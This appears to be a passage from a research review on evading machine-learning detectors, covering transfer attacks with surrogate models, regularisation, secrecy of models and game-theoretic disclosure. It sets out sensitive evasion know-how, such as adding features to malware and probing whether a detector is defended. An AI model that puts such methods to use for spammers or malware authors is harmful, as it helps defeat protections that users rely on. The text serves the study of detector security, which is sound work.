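An owner can learn more about their own detector from results showing that evasion is easy than from results showing that it is hard. Nelson and colleagues' search works on every detector in the families it covers, whatever the weights. An exponential lower bound only means that no method works efficiently on every member of a family, so the owner's detector may still be easy to evade. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, for example, the simulated spammer usually ended up within 17 per cent of the optimum, even though the underlying problem is NP-complete. Ciphers need to be hard to break for practically every key, and nobody has proved anything comparable about evading a spam filter.

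The results about easy evasion are also limited, because they assume a very capable attacker. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real answers may be noisy or incomplete, that attackers may know only some of the features, and that queries have to be real objects. A spammer might have to write an email that has particular values for all 57 Spambase features. Recovering a network exactly is even more demanding, because it relies on tiny, precise changes to the input, and an email can only contain a word such as "free" a whole number of times. The recovery attacks also depend on how neural networks are built, so they do not apply to random forests.

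Polynomial growth can still mean an impractical number of queries. Sending 261,000 test messages would be hard for a spammer, and sending 600 million would be infeasible. The counts also weight all queries equally, although an attacker may lose an account when a message is flagged, and they apply only to a detector that doesn't change during the attack. Lowd and Meek asked whether what an attacker learns about a filter today would still be useful tomorrow if the provider retrains it frequently.

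The lower bounds favour the defender by assuming that the attacker knows only which family the detector belongs to and an example or two, and has to learn everything else through queries. They do not cover a spammer who has already trained a good surrogate model on their own mail and may need only one query, to confirm that a message passes.

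## Experiments on model complexity and attacks that transfer

A surrogate model is more useful to an attacker the more often attacks built on it transfer to the real detector. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018, presented at USENIX Security 2019), Demontis, Melis and colleagues measured transfer for a range of classifiers and examined how it relates to model complexity.

The attacker in these experiments never queries the target detector. They know which features it uses but not its training data, learning algorithm or weights. They collect similar data, label it without using the target, and train a surrogate. They then alter inputs, within a set limit on the amount of change, so that the surrogate misclassifies them as confidently as possible. Lowd and Meek's attacker instead looks for the smallest change that evades detection. An input that barely passes the surrogate may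 still be caught by the target if their decision boundaries differ slightly, so an attacker who relies on transfer does better to change the input more than the surrogate requires.

The researchers used five kinds of classifier. Three were linear: a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples; logistic regression, which outputs a probability; and a ridge classifier, which fits the labels by least squares. The other two, an SVM with an RBF kernel and a neural network with two hidden layers, could learn curved boundaries. They trained each kind once with weak regularisation and once with strong regularisation, which gave ten surrogates. Regularisation penalises large weights during training, so the model is smoother and follows individual training examples less closely. The targets were the same ten designs, trained on different data,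 plus two random forests of 30 trees each.

The evasion experiments used handwritten digits (distinguishing 8s from 9s in 784-pixel images) and Android malware. A third dataset, photographs of faces, was used only to test poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead of altering the inputs.

### Why a change that fools one model fools another

A model's loss on an input measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. For malware, a higher loss means the detector is closer to passing it as harmless, or passes it with more confidence. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature changes. Its size shows how sensitive the model is to small changes, and its direction shows which combination of them raises the loss fastest.

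Suppose the attacker makes a change of size ε, small enough for the loss to rise in roughly a straight line. Each feature then contributes its own change multiplied by its entry in the target's gradient. The sum of these contributions equals the size of the change, times the size of the gradient, times the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker cannot see the target's gradient and follows the surrogate's instead, which gives

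rise in the target's loss ≈ *ε* × |*g*| × cos *θ*

where |*g*| is the size of the target's gradient and *θ* is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. With a change of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.4, a target whose gradient has size 2 sees its loss rise by 0.1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the gradient has size 0.5, the loss rises by only 0.02. The size of the surrogate's gradient does not matter, because the attacker uses only its direction.

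Secrecy and complexity affect different parts of this formula. Hiding the model can only lower the cosine, which is 1 for an attacker who knows the model and can follow its gradient. Against such an attacker, the loss would rise by 0.2 on the first target and by 0.05 on the second. The second target is therefore safer with its model published than the first is with its model hidden (0.05 against 0.08). If the surrogate's gradient lined up less well with the target's, giving a cosine of 0.1, the loss of the hidden first target would rise by only 0.02, and hiding the model would protect it more than smoothing it.

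The formula is an approximation that works for small changes, or for larger ones if the model is nearly linear. Even then, an input gets past the detector only if the rise in loss is large enough to cross the threshold. The formula still predicted the results fairly well. For each pair of surrogate and target, Demontis and colleagues took the ratio of the error from the transferred attack to the error from an attack on the target itself. This ratio's correlation with the cosine was 0.91 on digits and 0.69 on Android malware.

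The formula changes slightly when the attacker can alter only a few features, as in the malware experiment. The attacker then picks the features with the largest entries in the surrogate's gradient, and the target's sensitivity depends on the largest entry in its own gradient. Spreading a linear spam filter's weight over many words therefore makes its gradient smaller by this measure, even though the filter becomes more complex in the ordinary sense.

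### Weakly regularised targets were easier to evade

The Android data came from DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate apps and 5,000 malicious ones. An app counted as malicious if at least five of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. Each app has about a million yes/no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a suspicious web address, and the researchers kept the 5,000 most informative. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of legitimate apps. They then added up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malware samples but removed none, because removing features might have broken the malware.

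The table gives the percentage of malware that each target missed. In the first pair of columns, the attacker knew the target and added five features. In the second pair, the attacker had only a surrogate and added 30 features, and the figures are averages of the published rates over all ten surrogates.

| Target | Known model, 5 features: weak regularisation | Known model, 5 features: strong regularisation | Surrogate only, 30 features: weak regularisation | Surrogate only, 30 features: strong regularisation |
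|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 98 | 27 | 91 | 54 |
| Logistic regression | 84 | 57 | 88 | 81 |
| Ridge classifier | 99 | 34 | 42 | 39 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 49 | 17 | 51 | 34 |
| Neural network | 57 | 35 | 73 | 61 |

The weakly regularised version was easier to evade in every row, whether or not the attacker knew the model. The differences were large when the attacker knew the model, but for ridge and logistic regression they were small when the attack had to transfer. The general pattern follows from the formula, because weak regularisation produces larger gradients. In their conference slides, Demontis and colleagues give a gradient size of 0.16 for the weakly regularised SVM with an RBF kernel and 0.08 for the strongly regularised one. If nothing else differed, the same attack would raise the first model's loss twice as much as the second's.

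However, the strongly regularised neural network missed 11 per cent of unaltered malware, while the weakly regularised one missed 5 per cent. An owner who faces mostly unaltered malware might reasonably prefer the weakly regularised one, even though it is easier to evade.

In the malware tests, the two random forests were by far the hardest targets. On average they missed about 8 per cent of the altered malware, compared with 5 per cent of the unaltered malware, and no surrogate's attacks got more than 15 per cent of the altered malware past them. On the digits, however, the forests were the easiest targets. A small change to the image raised their error rate from 2 per cent to about 50 per cent, while the same amount of change never raised any other target's error rate above 28 per cent. The researchers examined the trees and found rules that depended on tiny differences. One tree classified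 a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

The attack on digits changed almost every pixel slightly, so it was likely to cross at least one such threshold in every tree. The malware attack changed at most 30 of 5,000 features, and most trees used none of them. A forest's resistance therefore depends on what the attacker can change. The poor result of Sethi and colleagues' forest on Spambase is another reason not to assume that ensembles are safe in general. The malware experiment also did not test attacks designed specifically for trees, because all ten surrogates were other kinds of model.

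### What hiding the model was worth

In the same experiment, withholding the model roughly halved the evasion rate when the attacker could add only a few features, but made little difference when they could add many. With five added features, an attacker who knew the weakly regularised neural network got 57 per cent of the malware past it, while an attacker without that knowledge got 27 per cent past it using the best of the ten surrogates. With 30 added features, the figures were 100 and 92 per cent.

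The ridge classifier gained more from secrecy. When the attacker knew the model, adding five features to malware got 99 per cent of it past the weakly regularised version. With a ridge classifier as the surrogate, the rate was 44 or 50 per cent, depending on the regularisation. With any other kind of surrogate, it never exceeded 15 per cent. Ridge surrogates worked better because their gradients were closer to the target's, with a cosine similarity of just over 0.5, compared with 0.18 or less for the others.

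This is evidence that secrecy helps, but an owner would have to choose an algorithm that few attackers try and keep that choice secret. An attacker could train one surrogate of each kind and send a few test inputs to see which works. They could also add more features. With 30 added, attacks built with a logistic regression surrogate got past the same ridge classifier up to 61 per cent of the time.

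In this experiment, as in Sethi and colleagues', the attacker knew which properties of an app the detector examines, so the results do not show how much hiding them would help.

### Simple surrogates transferred better

The surrogate's complexity affects the attack differently. A weakly regularised surrogate fits noise in its training data, so its loss has bumps and dips that would lie elsewhere if the attacker had collected a different sample. An attack that follows this surrogate's gradient may stop on one of these bumps, where the surrogate is badly wrong but the target is not. A strongly regularised surrogate fits less of this noise, so what fools it is more likely to reflect something both models learned from the data.

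Demontis and colleagues measured this by retraining each surrogate on ten different samples and recording how much its loss varied at the same attack point. Surrogates with more variable losses produced attacks that transferred less well. On the malware data with 30 added features, attacks from the weakly regularised linear SVM got 43 per cent of samples past the twelve targets on average, and attacks from the strongly regularised one got 62 per cent past. Weakly regularised surrogates also did worse in the other four pairs: 53 against 64 per cent for logistic regression, 25 against 44 for ridge, 51 against 62 for the SVM with an RBF kernel, and 58 against 62 for the neural network.

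The surrogate didn't need to be as flexible as the target. Attacks from the strongly regularised linear SVM got 84 per cent of malware past the weakly regularised neural network and 90 per cent past the strongly regularised one. In these tests a nonlinear boundary did little to protect a detector against an attacker with a linear model. (The second figure is an exception to the general pattern for targets, which holds for the average over surrogates.)

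The attacker also didn't need as much data as the owner. With only a fifth of the surrogate training data, attacks built on the strongly regularised linear SVM evaded the targets 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62 per cent using the full set. The data did have to resemble the target's, which is easier to arrange for spam or Android apps than for, say, a bank's record of fraudulent payments.

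An irregular target can also hinder an attacker who knows it, because following its gradient may lead to a poor local optimum, where no small change helps although a better point exists elsewhere. An attack computed on a smooth surrogate can avoid that optimum. Demontis and colleagues found that transferred attacks beat direct ones in some of their poisoning tests, and they cite earlier work that found the same for evasion. Some of the protection that a jagged boundary seems to offer against direct attacks may therefore disappear once the attacker uses a smoother model.

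For poisoning, the best surrogates were usually regularised about as strongly as the target, so the advice to choose a simple surrogate did not hold. In the experiments on faces, simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly, which the researchers attribute to the small training sets of 300 photographs.

### What these experiments mean by complexity

In the malware experiment, the weakly and strongly regularised linear SVMs each had 5,000 features and one weight per feature. The two neural networks had the same number of layers and neurons as each other. "High complexity" here means that training let the model fit its data more closely, not that the model was larger. A closer fit tends to produce larger gradients and a more variable loss.

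Owners who talk about making a detector more complex usually mean adding features, layers or component models. Demontis and colleagues did not vary these, so their results do not refute the claim that such additions protect a detector. They also warn against comparing complexity between learning algorithms. In the digit experiments, the weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest target. Nonlinear models tended to be harder to evade than linear ones, which suggests that one kind of complexity may help.

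The results count against the idea that a detector with a more irregular boundary must be safer because outsiders will find it harder to work out. An owner can test this for their own detector by measuring its gradients or by attacking it. Adding features might make the gradients smaller if training spreads the weight among them, or larger if it gives a few rare features a lot of weight. The owner cannot tell which has happened from the number of features alone.

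### Larger surrogates against commercial services

The most complex surrogate in the 2018 experiments was a neural network with two hidden layers. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a network of that design to sort photographs into ten classes, and it got only about 15 per cent of them right. Because that design was too simple for the task, they used much larger networks to attack the image recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, whose models they could not see.

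They defined a surrogate's complexity by its number of layers and parameters. Their main comparison used three sizes of ResNet, a standard image classifier design, with 18, 34 and 50 layers. They altered each of 200 photographs of objects in 180 ways, by varying the surrogate, its training and the attack method, and sent the resulting 36,000 images to the services. They did the same with 200 photographs of faces, which the services had to classify as male or female (Google did not offer this classification).

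For objects, the number of layers made no measurable difference. For faces, the smallest network was the best surrogate, but it beat the largest by only about two percentage points. The researchers then tried four sizes of VGG, another standard design, on the object photographs. The 16-layer network caused 7.8 percentage points more errors than the 11-layer one, while the 13-layer and 19-layer networks did no better than the 11-layer one. When they attacked a VGG network of their own, the 34-layer ResNet was a better surrogate than the smaller and larger ResNets. Mao and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better as the surrogate gets deeper, but only up to a point, after which they transfer worse.

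The evidence for a best size is weaker than the evidence that size matters little. The VGG comparison used only one pretrained network of each size, so the 16-layer network may have done well for reasons unrelated to its depth. In the main comparison on objects, the choice of service, the surrogate's training and the attack method together explained 90 per cent of the variation in error rates, and adding the number of layers as a factor explained no more of it.

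Mao and colleagues varied something different from the earlier work on surrogates, so their results do not contradict its finding. A deep network with strong regularisation can have a smoother loss than a shallow network without it. Mao and colleagues did not measure how variable their surrogates' losses were, because doing so would have taken too much computation. They confirmed the earlier finding about gradient size on their own targets, but could not check it on the commercial services, which do not reveal their gradients.

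Two of their other results fit the idea that an attacker can follow a surrogate too closely. Attacks that took a single step along the surrogate's gradient caused more errors in the target than attacks that refined the image over many steps. Pretraining the surrogates on a larger set of photographs made them about 5 per cent more accurate, but their attacks then caused slightly fewer errors on objects.

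The average attack did poorly against all four services. They mislabelled between 6 per cent (Alibaba) and 23 per cent (Google) of the altered images of objects, including any they would have mislabelled without the alteration. These rates are far below those on DREBIN. The commercial models were probably much larger than the surrogates and had learned from different data, so the results give some support to keeping models and training data private. But the averages include many weak attack methods, and a serious attacker would choose a better one.

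### The DUMB study

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested attacks in which the attacker's surrogate model differs from the target in known ways. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and class balance. They collected photographs from two search engines for three tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women) and trained 72 models with three architectures and four class balances. They ran almost 13,000 tests of attacks from one model to another.

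A difference in architecture between surrogate and target was the greatest obstacle to attacks. Most attacks worked much better when the two shared an architecture, and often failed almost completely when they did not. In those cases, crude changes such as covering part of the picture with a black box sometimes worked better than an attack based on a surrogate. This is clearer evidence for hiding the architecture than the malware experiment provides, though that experiment used much simpler models.

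The study also reports that simple surrogates are not always the best, and says that this disagrees with Demontis and colleagues. Its own results make this hard to accept. It measures complexity by the number of parameters, which is 11 million for ResNet, 61 million for AlexNet and 132 million for VGG. By that measure, the simplest model (ResNet) was the most effective surrogate and the most complex (VGG) was the easiest target, as the earlier work would suggest. The order changes if we count layers, because this ResNet has 18 and this VGG has 11. The experiments can't show which measure is right, because the three architectures differ in many other ways.

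Class balance matters especially for detectors because harmful inputs are usually the minority. Alecci and colleagues found that when the target was trained on four times as many examples of one class as of the other, attackers could easily make the rarer class pass for the common one, but the reverse was very hard. A malware detector trained mostly on legitimate apps could have the same weakness, though the experiment used photographs of men and women.

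### Later tests of the surrogate

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied the same scheme to five detectors of faked images of faces. The strongest attack succeeded on 99.6 per cent of images when surrogate and target were the same model, and on 89.8 per cent when their architectures differed. The success rate of another attack, designed for deepfake detectors, fell from 85.8 to 59.9 per cent. Hiding the architecture therefore helped much less against the strongest attack than the 2023 study would suggest.

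Serrano and colleagues also report that the strongest attack succeeded on 66.7 per cent of images when both the architecture and the dataset differed. This is little evidence about the value of keeping training data secret, because all the models had learned from the same dataset and only the attacked images came from another one. The detectors were much less accurate on those images even without an attack, so some of the 66.7 per cent must be ordinary mistakes.

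They then used adversarial training, which meant retraining the detectors with attacked images in the training data. Before retraining, the three attacks had an average success rate of 68.7 per cent when transferred between different architectures. The rate fell to 14.4 per cent for detectors trained on images from the strongest attack, which was crafted against several surrogates. Adversarial training thus protected the detectors far more than hiding their architecture did. On images from the second dataset, however, the same training only reduced the rate from 55.8 to 54.1 per cent, and training on a weaker attack made the detectors easier to fool.

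The attackers in that test used only surrogates without adversarial training, which may have made the defence look stronger than it is. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than those made on ordinary ones, although adversarially trained models are harder to attack directly. This agrees with the earlier finding that smoother surrogates work better, this time on much larger image classifiers and again without querying the target. Transfer does not seem to keep improving as surrogates become more robust, since *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no correlation among defended surrogates between robustness and how well their attacks transferred.

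Attackers can also use several surrogates at once. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) argues from theory that these should differ from one another, because a varied set is more likely to include the target's weaknesses. Demontis and colleagues had suggested that a single strongly regularised surrogate gives a similar benefit with less computation. An unusual model protects its owner from these attacks only if none of the attacker's surrogates shares its weaknesses.

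*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) reports that the common test of transfer, which uses a single surrogate, can overestimate how well an attack method transfers, because a favourable choice of surrogate is enough to produce a high success rate. It also describes how a surrogate can be too sensitive. If many pixels affect the surrogate's output, the attack may rely on some that the target smooths out or ignores, and much of the change to the image is then wasted.

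The DREBIN results also depend on the choice of surrogate. Attacks built on the best surrogate got 92 per cent of the malware past the weakly regularised neural network, compared with an average of 73 per cent across all ten surrogates and 9 per cent for the worst. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot know in advance how well their surrogate will work.

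## Game-theoretic models of what the defender should disclose

An owner who says little about a detector can make it harder for an attacker to choose a good surrogate, but the attacker may still work out what a sensible owner would have done. Game theory studies such choices, where each side's best move depends on the other's. It can also be used to measure the value of secrecy, by comparing how well the owner does when the attacker knows the owner's choice and when the attacker does not.

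### Guessing whether a model is defended

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum studied the value of hiding whether the owner has defended a model against altered inputs. They collected 181 image classifiers, 92 ordinary and 89 defended. Other researchers had built the defended models to withstand altered inputs, for instance through adversarial training. Eighteen models served as surrogates and the rest as targets. They ran nine attacks, none of which queried the target, on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

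Attacks usually worked best when the surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks raised the error rate by an average of 71 percentage points when built on undefended surrogates and 19 when built on defended ones. Against defended models, the increases were 2.5 points with undefended surrogates and 8.1 with defended ones. On ImageNet, the corresponding increases were 33 and 7 points against undefended models, and 1.7 and 4.0 against defended ones. Matching the surrogate to the target therefore made an attack between two and five times as effective. On average, the advantage of adversarially trained surrogates reported in *Defense That Attacks* appeared here only when the target was also defended.

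### Two games with the same payoffs

Fenaux and colleagues turned these results into games. The owner deploys either an undefended or a defended model, and the attacker picks either kind of surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate on the altered images, including mistakes it would have made anyway. The owner wants to minimise this rate, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives the percentage error rates for one of the strongest attacks (VNI-FGSM) on ImageNet.

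| Attacker's surrogate | Owner deploys undefended model | Owner deploys defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

In the Stackelberg game, the owner chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The attacker responds to an undefended model with an undefended surrogate, which gives an error rate of 58.16 per cent, and to a defended model with a defended surrogate, which gives 36.41 per cent. The owner therefore deploys the defended model.

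In the Nash game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Suppose the owner always deploys the defended model. The attacker will then use a defended surrogate, but against that surrogate the owner would have a lower error rate with the undefended model (34.84 rather than 36.41). If the owner switches, the attacker will switch too, and the error rate will rise to 58.16. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides have to randomise.

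The owner should deploy the undefended model with a probability *q* that makes the attacker's two surrogates equally good:

58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*)

This gives *q* = 6.40 / 29.72, or about 21.5 per cent. The expected error rate is then 36.07 per cent whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The benefit of secrecy is the difference between the two games, 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 percentage points, or about one image in 300.

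On CIFAR-10, secrecy does not help the owner against the same attack. The defended model has the lower error rate whichever surrogate the attacker uses (15.68 against 85.55 per cent with one, 29.47 against 29.82 with the other), so the attacker can predict that the owner will deploy it. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose the attack as well as the surrogate, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

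Secrecy helps more against an attacker who guesses badly about whether the model is defended. Most earlier evaluations of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates. Against an attacker who does the same with VNI-FGSM, hiding that a model is defended gains the owner 6.4 points on ImageNet and 13.8 on CIFAR-10. That benefit disappears once attackers realise that a sensible owner will usually defend the model.

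### What the owner has to hide

Secrecy is worth 0.34 points in this game because the defence makes models less accurate on unaltered images. The defended models misclassified 28.3 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and the undefended ones 24.2 per cent. Attacks built with a defended surrogate add more errors to an undefended model than to a defended one (10.6 points against 8.1), but the undefended model still makes slightly fewer errors overall because it starts out more accurate. The game also assumes that the attacker alters every image. If the attacker altered only half, secrecy would be worth 0.61 points by the same calculation, because accuracy on unaltered images would count for more.

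The Stackelberg game requires the owner to commit to one model and announce it. An owner could instead pick the model at random, announce the odds (21.5 per cent undefended, 78.5 per cent defended), and keep only the result of the draw secret. Knowing the odds would not help the attacker, since both surrogates do equally well against that mix. This would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, with the result of the draw serving as the key.

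An attacker might discover the result of the draw by probing. Fenaux and colleagues set aside attacks that use queries because owners can limit the number of queries, but they also note that an attacker with query access can react to the owner's choice, as in the Stackelberg game. The attacker needs few queries to learn whether the model is defended. Suppose the attacker sends 20 ImageNet photographs altered with an undefended surrogate, and concludes that the model is undefended if it mislabels nine or more. If the rates in the table apply to this model and its mistakes are independent, the conclusion will be right about nine times in ten. A limit that still lets ordinary customers use the service is unlikely to prevent 20 queries. The owner could make a new draw for every input, so that past answers can't be used to predict the next draw, but an attacker who can resend an input would then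 get a new chance each time.

The experiment also differs from an attack on a working detector. Any wrong label counted as a success, whereas a malware author needs the detector to mistake malware for a harmless program. The surrogates were trained on the same public datasets as the targets, so the attacker already had the right kind of training data. The paper tested the disclosure of only one fact, though it treats the result as an indicator of a general conflict between transparency and security. Demontis and colleagues' malware experiment, in which hiding the whole model roughly halved the evasion rate for small changes, is better evidence of what an owner can gain by hiding more.

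### When secrecy costs the owner accuracy

In a zero-sum game, the classifier's owner never benefits from telling the other side anything. The owner can benefit if they want to accept some of the people being classified. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation, with a bank that approves or denies loans as its main example.

Applicants in the model can change their features at a cost, for instance by taking out more credit cards. Approval is worth 1 unit to an applicant and denial −1, so changing features is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2 units and leads to approval. The bank anticipates this and sets a stricter rule than it otherwise would. Applicants respond to the rule itself if the bank publishes it. Otherwise, they estimate the rule from other people's features and outcomes and respond to their estimate.

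The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate with a secret rule minus its error rate with the same rule published. A positive value means that secrecy makes the bank less accurate. The researchers assume an optimistic bank, which hides the rule but still designs it as if applicants knew it.

Suppose applicants' credit scores are spread evenly from 500 to 700, and those who score 600 or more would repay. Applicants find it worth the effort to raise their scores by at most 50 points. If the bank publishes a threshold of 650, everyone who would repay can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

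Now suppose the bank hides the threshold and applicants estimate that it is 640. This estimate misclassifies only the 5 per cent of applicants who score between 640 and 650. However, applicants between 600 and 640 raise their scores only to 640, and those between 640 and 650 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank denies loans to both groups, a quarter of all applicants, although every one would have repaid. The price of opacity is therefore 25 percentage points. An overestimate does less damage. If applicants think the threshold is 660, only those between 600 and 610 are denied loans they would have repaid, because they think they cannot reach the threshold and do not try. The price of opacity is then 5 points.

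The example assumes that applicants aim exactly at their estimated threshold. With a ten-point safety margin, those who guessed 640 would have avoided most of the damage.

### The condition for a positive price

Ghalme and colleagues prove that a small error in the applicants' estimate can have a large effect whenever many people are close enough to the threshold to try to reach it. Let *P* be the share of applicants whose outcome depends on whether they know the rule or only estimate it. The price of opacity is positive if

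*P* > 2(*e* + *ε*)

where *e* is the lowest error rate that any published rule of the same type could achieve, and *ε* is the extra error from the bank having learned its rule from limited data. Together, *e* + *ε* is the bank's error rate with its rule published. In the example *P* is 25 per cent and the right-hand side is zero.

Compared with a published rule, secrecy turns some of the bank's correct decisions into mistakes and corrects some of its mistakes. It cannot correct more mistakes than the bank would have made with the published rule, so if it changes more than twice that many outcomes, most of the changes must be new mistakes.

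Secrecy can also help the bank. If its rule is too lenient, hiding it may stop unqualified applicants from reaching the threshold. In one of the researchers' simulations, secrecy clearly benefited the bank no matter how many examples the applicants saw.

In another simulation, with normally distributed scores, keeping the rule secret raised the classifier's error rate by about 50 percentage points when each applicant saw only a few examples. The increase levelled off at about 30 points with 100 examples, although the applicants' estimates of the rule were nearly exact by then. The researchers also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, and simulated how applicants would change six of their features. There, the increase in error fell from about 9 points to about 4 as the number of examples grew to 4,096. When applicants had few examples, the secret rule rejected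 roughly half of the creditworthy people whom the published rule would have accepted. One simulated applicant would have got her loan without changing anything, but almost all of her contacts had been refused, so she changed her features and the classifier turned her down.

These percentages are illustrative, because the behaviour was simulated and the labels were Prosper's own credit grades, which are predictions of repayment. The result also depends on the bank's optimism. Secrecy hurts the bank because the bank no longer knows how applicants will respond. If it could predict their estimates, it could account for them when designing its rule. The researchers prove that, with enough data, the bank could learn a good rule that does this.

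### Honest applicants and attackers

The same theory can favour secrecy for a spam filter. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose outcome depends on secrecy would be accepted under the published rule and rejected under the secret one. In lending, many of these people deserve a loan. If they are spammers instead, the secret filter blocks spam that would pass a published one. The provider wants that result, so the price of opacity is negative.

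The provider of a real filter has to deal with both honest senders and spammers. A shop whose newsletter keeps landing in the junk folder may rewrite it, and if the shop misunderstands the filter, the new version may be junked too. Secrecy then causes the filter to junk legitimate mail, which some published advice to senders could have prevented. Whether secrecy helps the provider depends on how many honest senders it misleads compared with how many spammers it stops, and on how much it matters to junk legitimate mail or let spam through.

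Applicants and attackers also learn differently. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, applicants see a fixed set of other people's results and respond once. A spammer can choose queries, test messages on a surrogate model and try again. But applicants may also pool what they know. In Germany, a public campaign collected people's data to reverse engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue in *Adversaries With Incentives* that most opponents pursue their own goals, so training a classifier against opponents who want to harm it in any way possible makes it needlessly conservative. A spammer, for example, gains nothing when the filter junks someone else's legitimate mail. In the paper's experiments, even a little knowledge of opponents' goals was useful in training.

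### Later work on partial disclosure

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) also find, in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, that secrecy can backfire when a decision-maker updates the classifier as applicants arrive one at a time. Applicants know only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each classifier counts *γ* times as much as the one after it. Hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − *γ*), or ten if *γ* is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier can be the largest number of different starting profiles that applicants can make look the same.

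Part of the problem is that secrecy distorts the decision-maker's data. An applicant who knows the rule and cannot meet it has no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees their true features, whereas an applicant who has to guess may change their features and still fail. These bounds apply only to decision-makers who do not randomise, and only when some available classifier would make no mistakes once applicants had responded to it, which is unlikely for a real spam filter.

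*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) lets the decision-maker publish a list of possible rules that includes the true one. In one of its examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, applicants whose original score is at least 1.9 are qualified, and applicants will raise their score by up to one point if that guarantees acceptance. With full disclosure, the best threshold is 2, but everyone who scores 1 or more will raise their score to 2, and the classifier will judge only 55 per cent of applicants correctly.

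Suppose instead that applicants think there is a 90 per cent chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 2. Unqualified applicants go no further than 1.8, because the extra 10 per cent chance is not worth the effort of reaching 2. Qualified applicants are close enough to 2 to make the effort, so the classifier makes no mistakes. Cohen and colleagues present this as a benefit of partial disclosure, but applicants already believed that these were the only two possibilities, so they learn nothing from the published list, and saying nothing would have worked equally well. The example also depends on applicants being badly wrong about which threshold is more likely.

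In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the decision-maker chooses the rule and the published list of possible rules together. Applicants are cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule on the list. In a test on artificial data, accuracy was 88.4 per cent with full disclosure, 94.5 per cent with two possible rules and 99.2 per cent with three. Further tests suggested that a moderate amount of ambiguity was usually best. On US employment data, the researchers also trained a classifier for full disclosure and added ambiguity afterwards, much as Ghalme and colleagues' optimistic bank does. As they allowed more ambiguity, its accuracy soon fell to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing on that data.

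This approach works because applicants will not spend money or effort on a change that might fail. A spammer who can send thousands of cheap variants does not need a guarantee that any one of them will get through. They can write some messages for each rule on the list and see which ones arrive, so the list only shortens their search.

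## Tests of detectors designed to resist probing

Designers have tried to stop attackers from learning what a detector lets through by combining models, randomising the answers, leaving informative features out of the model, hiding the gradient that an attacker would follow, or building a secret key into the detector. The results depend heavily on whether the simulated attacker was adaptive, meaning that it knew about the defence and changed tactics to suit it.

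### Two attacks on detectors that answer yes or no

*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) extends the experiments in *'Security Theater'*. The attacker has the same knowledge and the same 1,000 probes, but must first find a starting point by submitting random combinations of feature values until the detector accepts one. This took an average of 50 tries or fewer on each of the ten datasets.

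In the simpler of the two attacks, the attacker randomly changes accepted inputs and keeps the results that also pass, which are called anchor points. The attacker makes larger changes when many inputs pass and smaller ones when few do. The attacker then blends pairs of anchor points to produce 2,000 attack samples. The other attack screens samples with a linear surrogate model.

The table gives the percentage of attack samples that passed, averaged over the ten datasets.

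| Detector | Anchor points | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 97.7 | 91.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.0 | 92.9 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 93.0 | 85.5 |
| Single decision tree | 82.8 | 62.2 |
| Random forest of 50 trees | 89.5 | 72.6 |

On nine of the ten datasets, combining fifty trees into a forest made little difference on average. The anchor-point attack got 91 per cent of samples past the single trees and 88 per cent past the forests, while the surrogate attack got 68 per cent past the trees and 70 per cent past the forests. The forest does worse overall only because of Spambase, where it let through almost everything and the single tree almost nothing. Nonlinear boundaries did help against the surrogate attack, which used a linear model throughout.

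Spambase is unusual because most of its features are close to zero in most emails, with a few very high values. Inputs spread evenly over the whole range therefore look unlike any real email. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute the single tree's resistance to its reliance on a few features, which random changes tend to miss. They suggest an attacker could compensate by working out part of the model and staying closer to the anchor points.

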